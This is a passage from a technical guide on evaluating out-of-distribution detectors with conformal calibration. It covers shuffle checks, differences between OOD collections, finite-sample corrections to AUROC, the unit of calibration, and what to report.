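Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a check of the code that doesn't require running the scoring function again for each trial. The developer stores the scores of all the held-out normal examples, shuffles them, splits them into calibration and test scores, and repeats the shuffle and split at least 100 times. The average false alarm rate should be very close to ℓ/(n+1). If the program leaves out the +1 in the p-value, then with 200 calibration and 1,000 test scores the average rate rises from 4.98% to 5.47%, which is far too small a change for a single test to reveal. Averaging over 1,000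 shuffles makes the mistake obvious because it reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 percentage points.

However, the false alarm rates in this check depend only on how the shuffle orders the ranks. Any pool of distinct scores will pass if the threshold is calculated correctly, even random numbers or the scores of training examples. The check can therefore find mistakes in the threshold calculation but not problems with the data. To test the data, a developer can calibrate on one week, camera or site and test on another. If the false alarm rates vary much more than the beta-binomial distribution predicts, the inputs from different weeks, cameras or sites are not exchangeable. Shuffling is more informative about detection rates, because their spread depends on the scores.

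Detectors without a fixed split have no equally simple law for their coverage. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) compare them in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* by repeating the whole procedure on many training sets, measuring the spread of the coverage, and finding the calibration-set size that would give the same spread with a single split.

### Several kinds of OOD input

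An average over OOD inputs can hide large differences. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares image scores on five OOD collections. GEN, a score based on the classifier's output probabilities, and ViM, which also uses its features, have almost the same average AUROC, 90.2% and 90.3%. ViM does better on the nature photographs of iNaturalist (99.3% to 97.5%), but GEN does better on SSB-hard, a collection chosen to be difficult (80.6% to 76.5%). *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that methods performed much worse on difficult collections and that their ranking changed.

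Easy OOD inputs may not show which scores work better. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports results for one set of eight scores with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. All eight had an AUROC above 0.998 on images of letters, but they ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 on the more similar images in CIFAR-100. A developer should therefore test with OOD inputs that resemble normal ones, as well as the kinds that would do the most damage in use.

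The number of inputs of each kind matters too. The chair-pushing robot's monitor, described earlier, detected 8 of 10 failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

When normal and OOD images come from different collections, a score may reflect differences in camera, compression or photographic style instead of the unfamiliar object. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, propose a control for systems that draw a box around each object. They score boxes from both collections that contain only background. The AUROC between the two groups should be 50%, and any other value means that the scores differ between collections even when no object is present. They also cite an analysis in which VOS, a well-known method, lost most of its advantage once normal and OOD objects came from the same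 collection.

### Correcting benchmark scores for finite test sets

A benchmark's AUROC also depends on a finite sample of normal inputs. For every threshold, the benchmark measures the share of normal test inputs above it, and by chance this share may be lower than the true false alarm rate. Novello and colleagues argue that benchmark results can therefore be too optimistic, which matters most when certifying a detector for a safety-critical system. The errors can go in either direction, but a ranking tends to put scores that are too high by chance at the top, and the leading method is often ahead by only a fraction of a point.

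Their correction treats the normal test inputs as a calibration set. At every threshold, it replaces the measured false alarm rate with an upper limit from the Monte Carlo adjustment described earlier, so that all the limits hold at once with probability 1−δ. The conformal AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate plotted against these limits. They apply the same correction to another common metric, FPR@TPR95, which is the false alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD inputs.

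Recalculating the results of 18 scores from the OpenOOD benchmark with the correction at δ = 0.01 lowered AUROC by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points and typically raised FPR@TPR95 by 2 to 3. The tests used three collections of normal images, each with similar ("near") and dissimilar ("far") OOD images. The score with the highest AUROC stayed first in all six comparisons, but a few scores with nearly equal AUROC swapped ranks. On near OOD images for ImageNet-200, for example, OpenMax was 0.08 points ahead of ODIN before the correction and 0.03 behind after it.

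Such small changes in order are unsurprising, because the correction raises every score's false alarm rates by the same rule. The correction gives a cautious estimate of each score's performance, but it does not test whether one score is better than another. It also does not adjust the measured detection rates, so a small OOD test set can still make a score look better than it is.

On ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection datasets with mostly smaller test sets, the correction often lowered the AUROC by around 0.1, even with the looser δ = 0.05. That is larger than many of the differences between methods. In one case, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.22. This looks like a calculation error, because a score that separates the two groups almost perfectly should keep a high corrected AUROC unless the test set is tiny. On another dataset, several methods fell only from 1.00 to 0.95.

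No later benchmark seems to have adopted the corrected metrics, but researchers still connect benchmark results to conformal tests. Lee, Park and Kang show that when the p-values of normal inputs are uniform, AUROC is 1 minus the average p-value of OOD inputs. They define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs missed at α = 0.05. Novello and colleagues use almost the same name for the share of normal inputs flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are detected, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

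Lee, Park and Kang also check false alarms separately by box size and by whether the box touches the edge of the image. In their illustration, half the boxes are small and half are large. Normal scores centre on 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, and OOD scores are 2 higher in each group, all with a standard deviation of 1.

| Thresholds | False alarms, small / large | Detections, small / large |
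|---|---|---|
| One for all boxes | 10% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| One for each size | 5% / 5% | 64% / 64% |

The overall false alarm rate is 5% in both rows, so measuring only this rate would not reveal the problem. With the single threshold, the detector cannot detect anything unfamiliar in a large box.

### What counts as one example

A test set may contain thousands of images and still represent very few independent cases. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) studied factory-inspection detectors that see only a few normal images of each product. With four images and leave-one-out calibration, a 20% false alarm target is just attainable. The false alarm rate was 34.1% on one type of artificially corrupted image from the MVTec collection, but the corresponding rates on the VisA collection were below the target. A developer who tested only on VisA would have concluded that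 the method was cautious.

They also tried to use data from other products to set a threshold for a new one. If each product category counts as one example, the earlier minimum of 59 examples for 95% confidence in a 5% limit becomes 59 categories, and a 20% limit needs 14. They had only three or four categories for this step, and in all 960 settings the procedure chose a threshold that never flags anything.

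Counting images instead gave 72 to 191 examples, and the procedure found usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the collections. But the guarantee on these thresholds covers only new images from the same mix of products. A factory that introduces a new product needs a guarantee that covers new products, and more photographs of the existing ones would not provide it.

### What to report

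*Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* criticises the habit of judging detectors with little regard to the threshold. A detector in use has one threshold, and a reader can judge it only with the following information:

- The calibration-set size n, given for each group if groups have separate thresholds.
- The unit of calibration, such as an image, a complete robot run or a product category. If several images come from the same scene, the report should give the number of scenes.
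- The target α, and whether it limits false alarms per input, false alarms per run or the false discovery rate in a batch.
- The type of guarantee. It may be marginal, or calibration-conditional with a stated δ, or there may be none, as with the basic leave-one-out detectors.
- The source of the calibration data, including when and where someone collected them, how they checked for stray OOD examples, and how the normal test inputs differ.
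- The detection rate at the α in use for each named kind of OOD input, with counts. "45 of 50 foggy images at α = 0.01" is more useful than an AUROC, especially beside the number of normal test inputs that the same threshold flagged.
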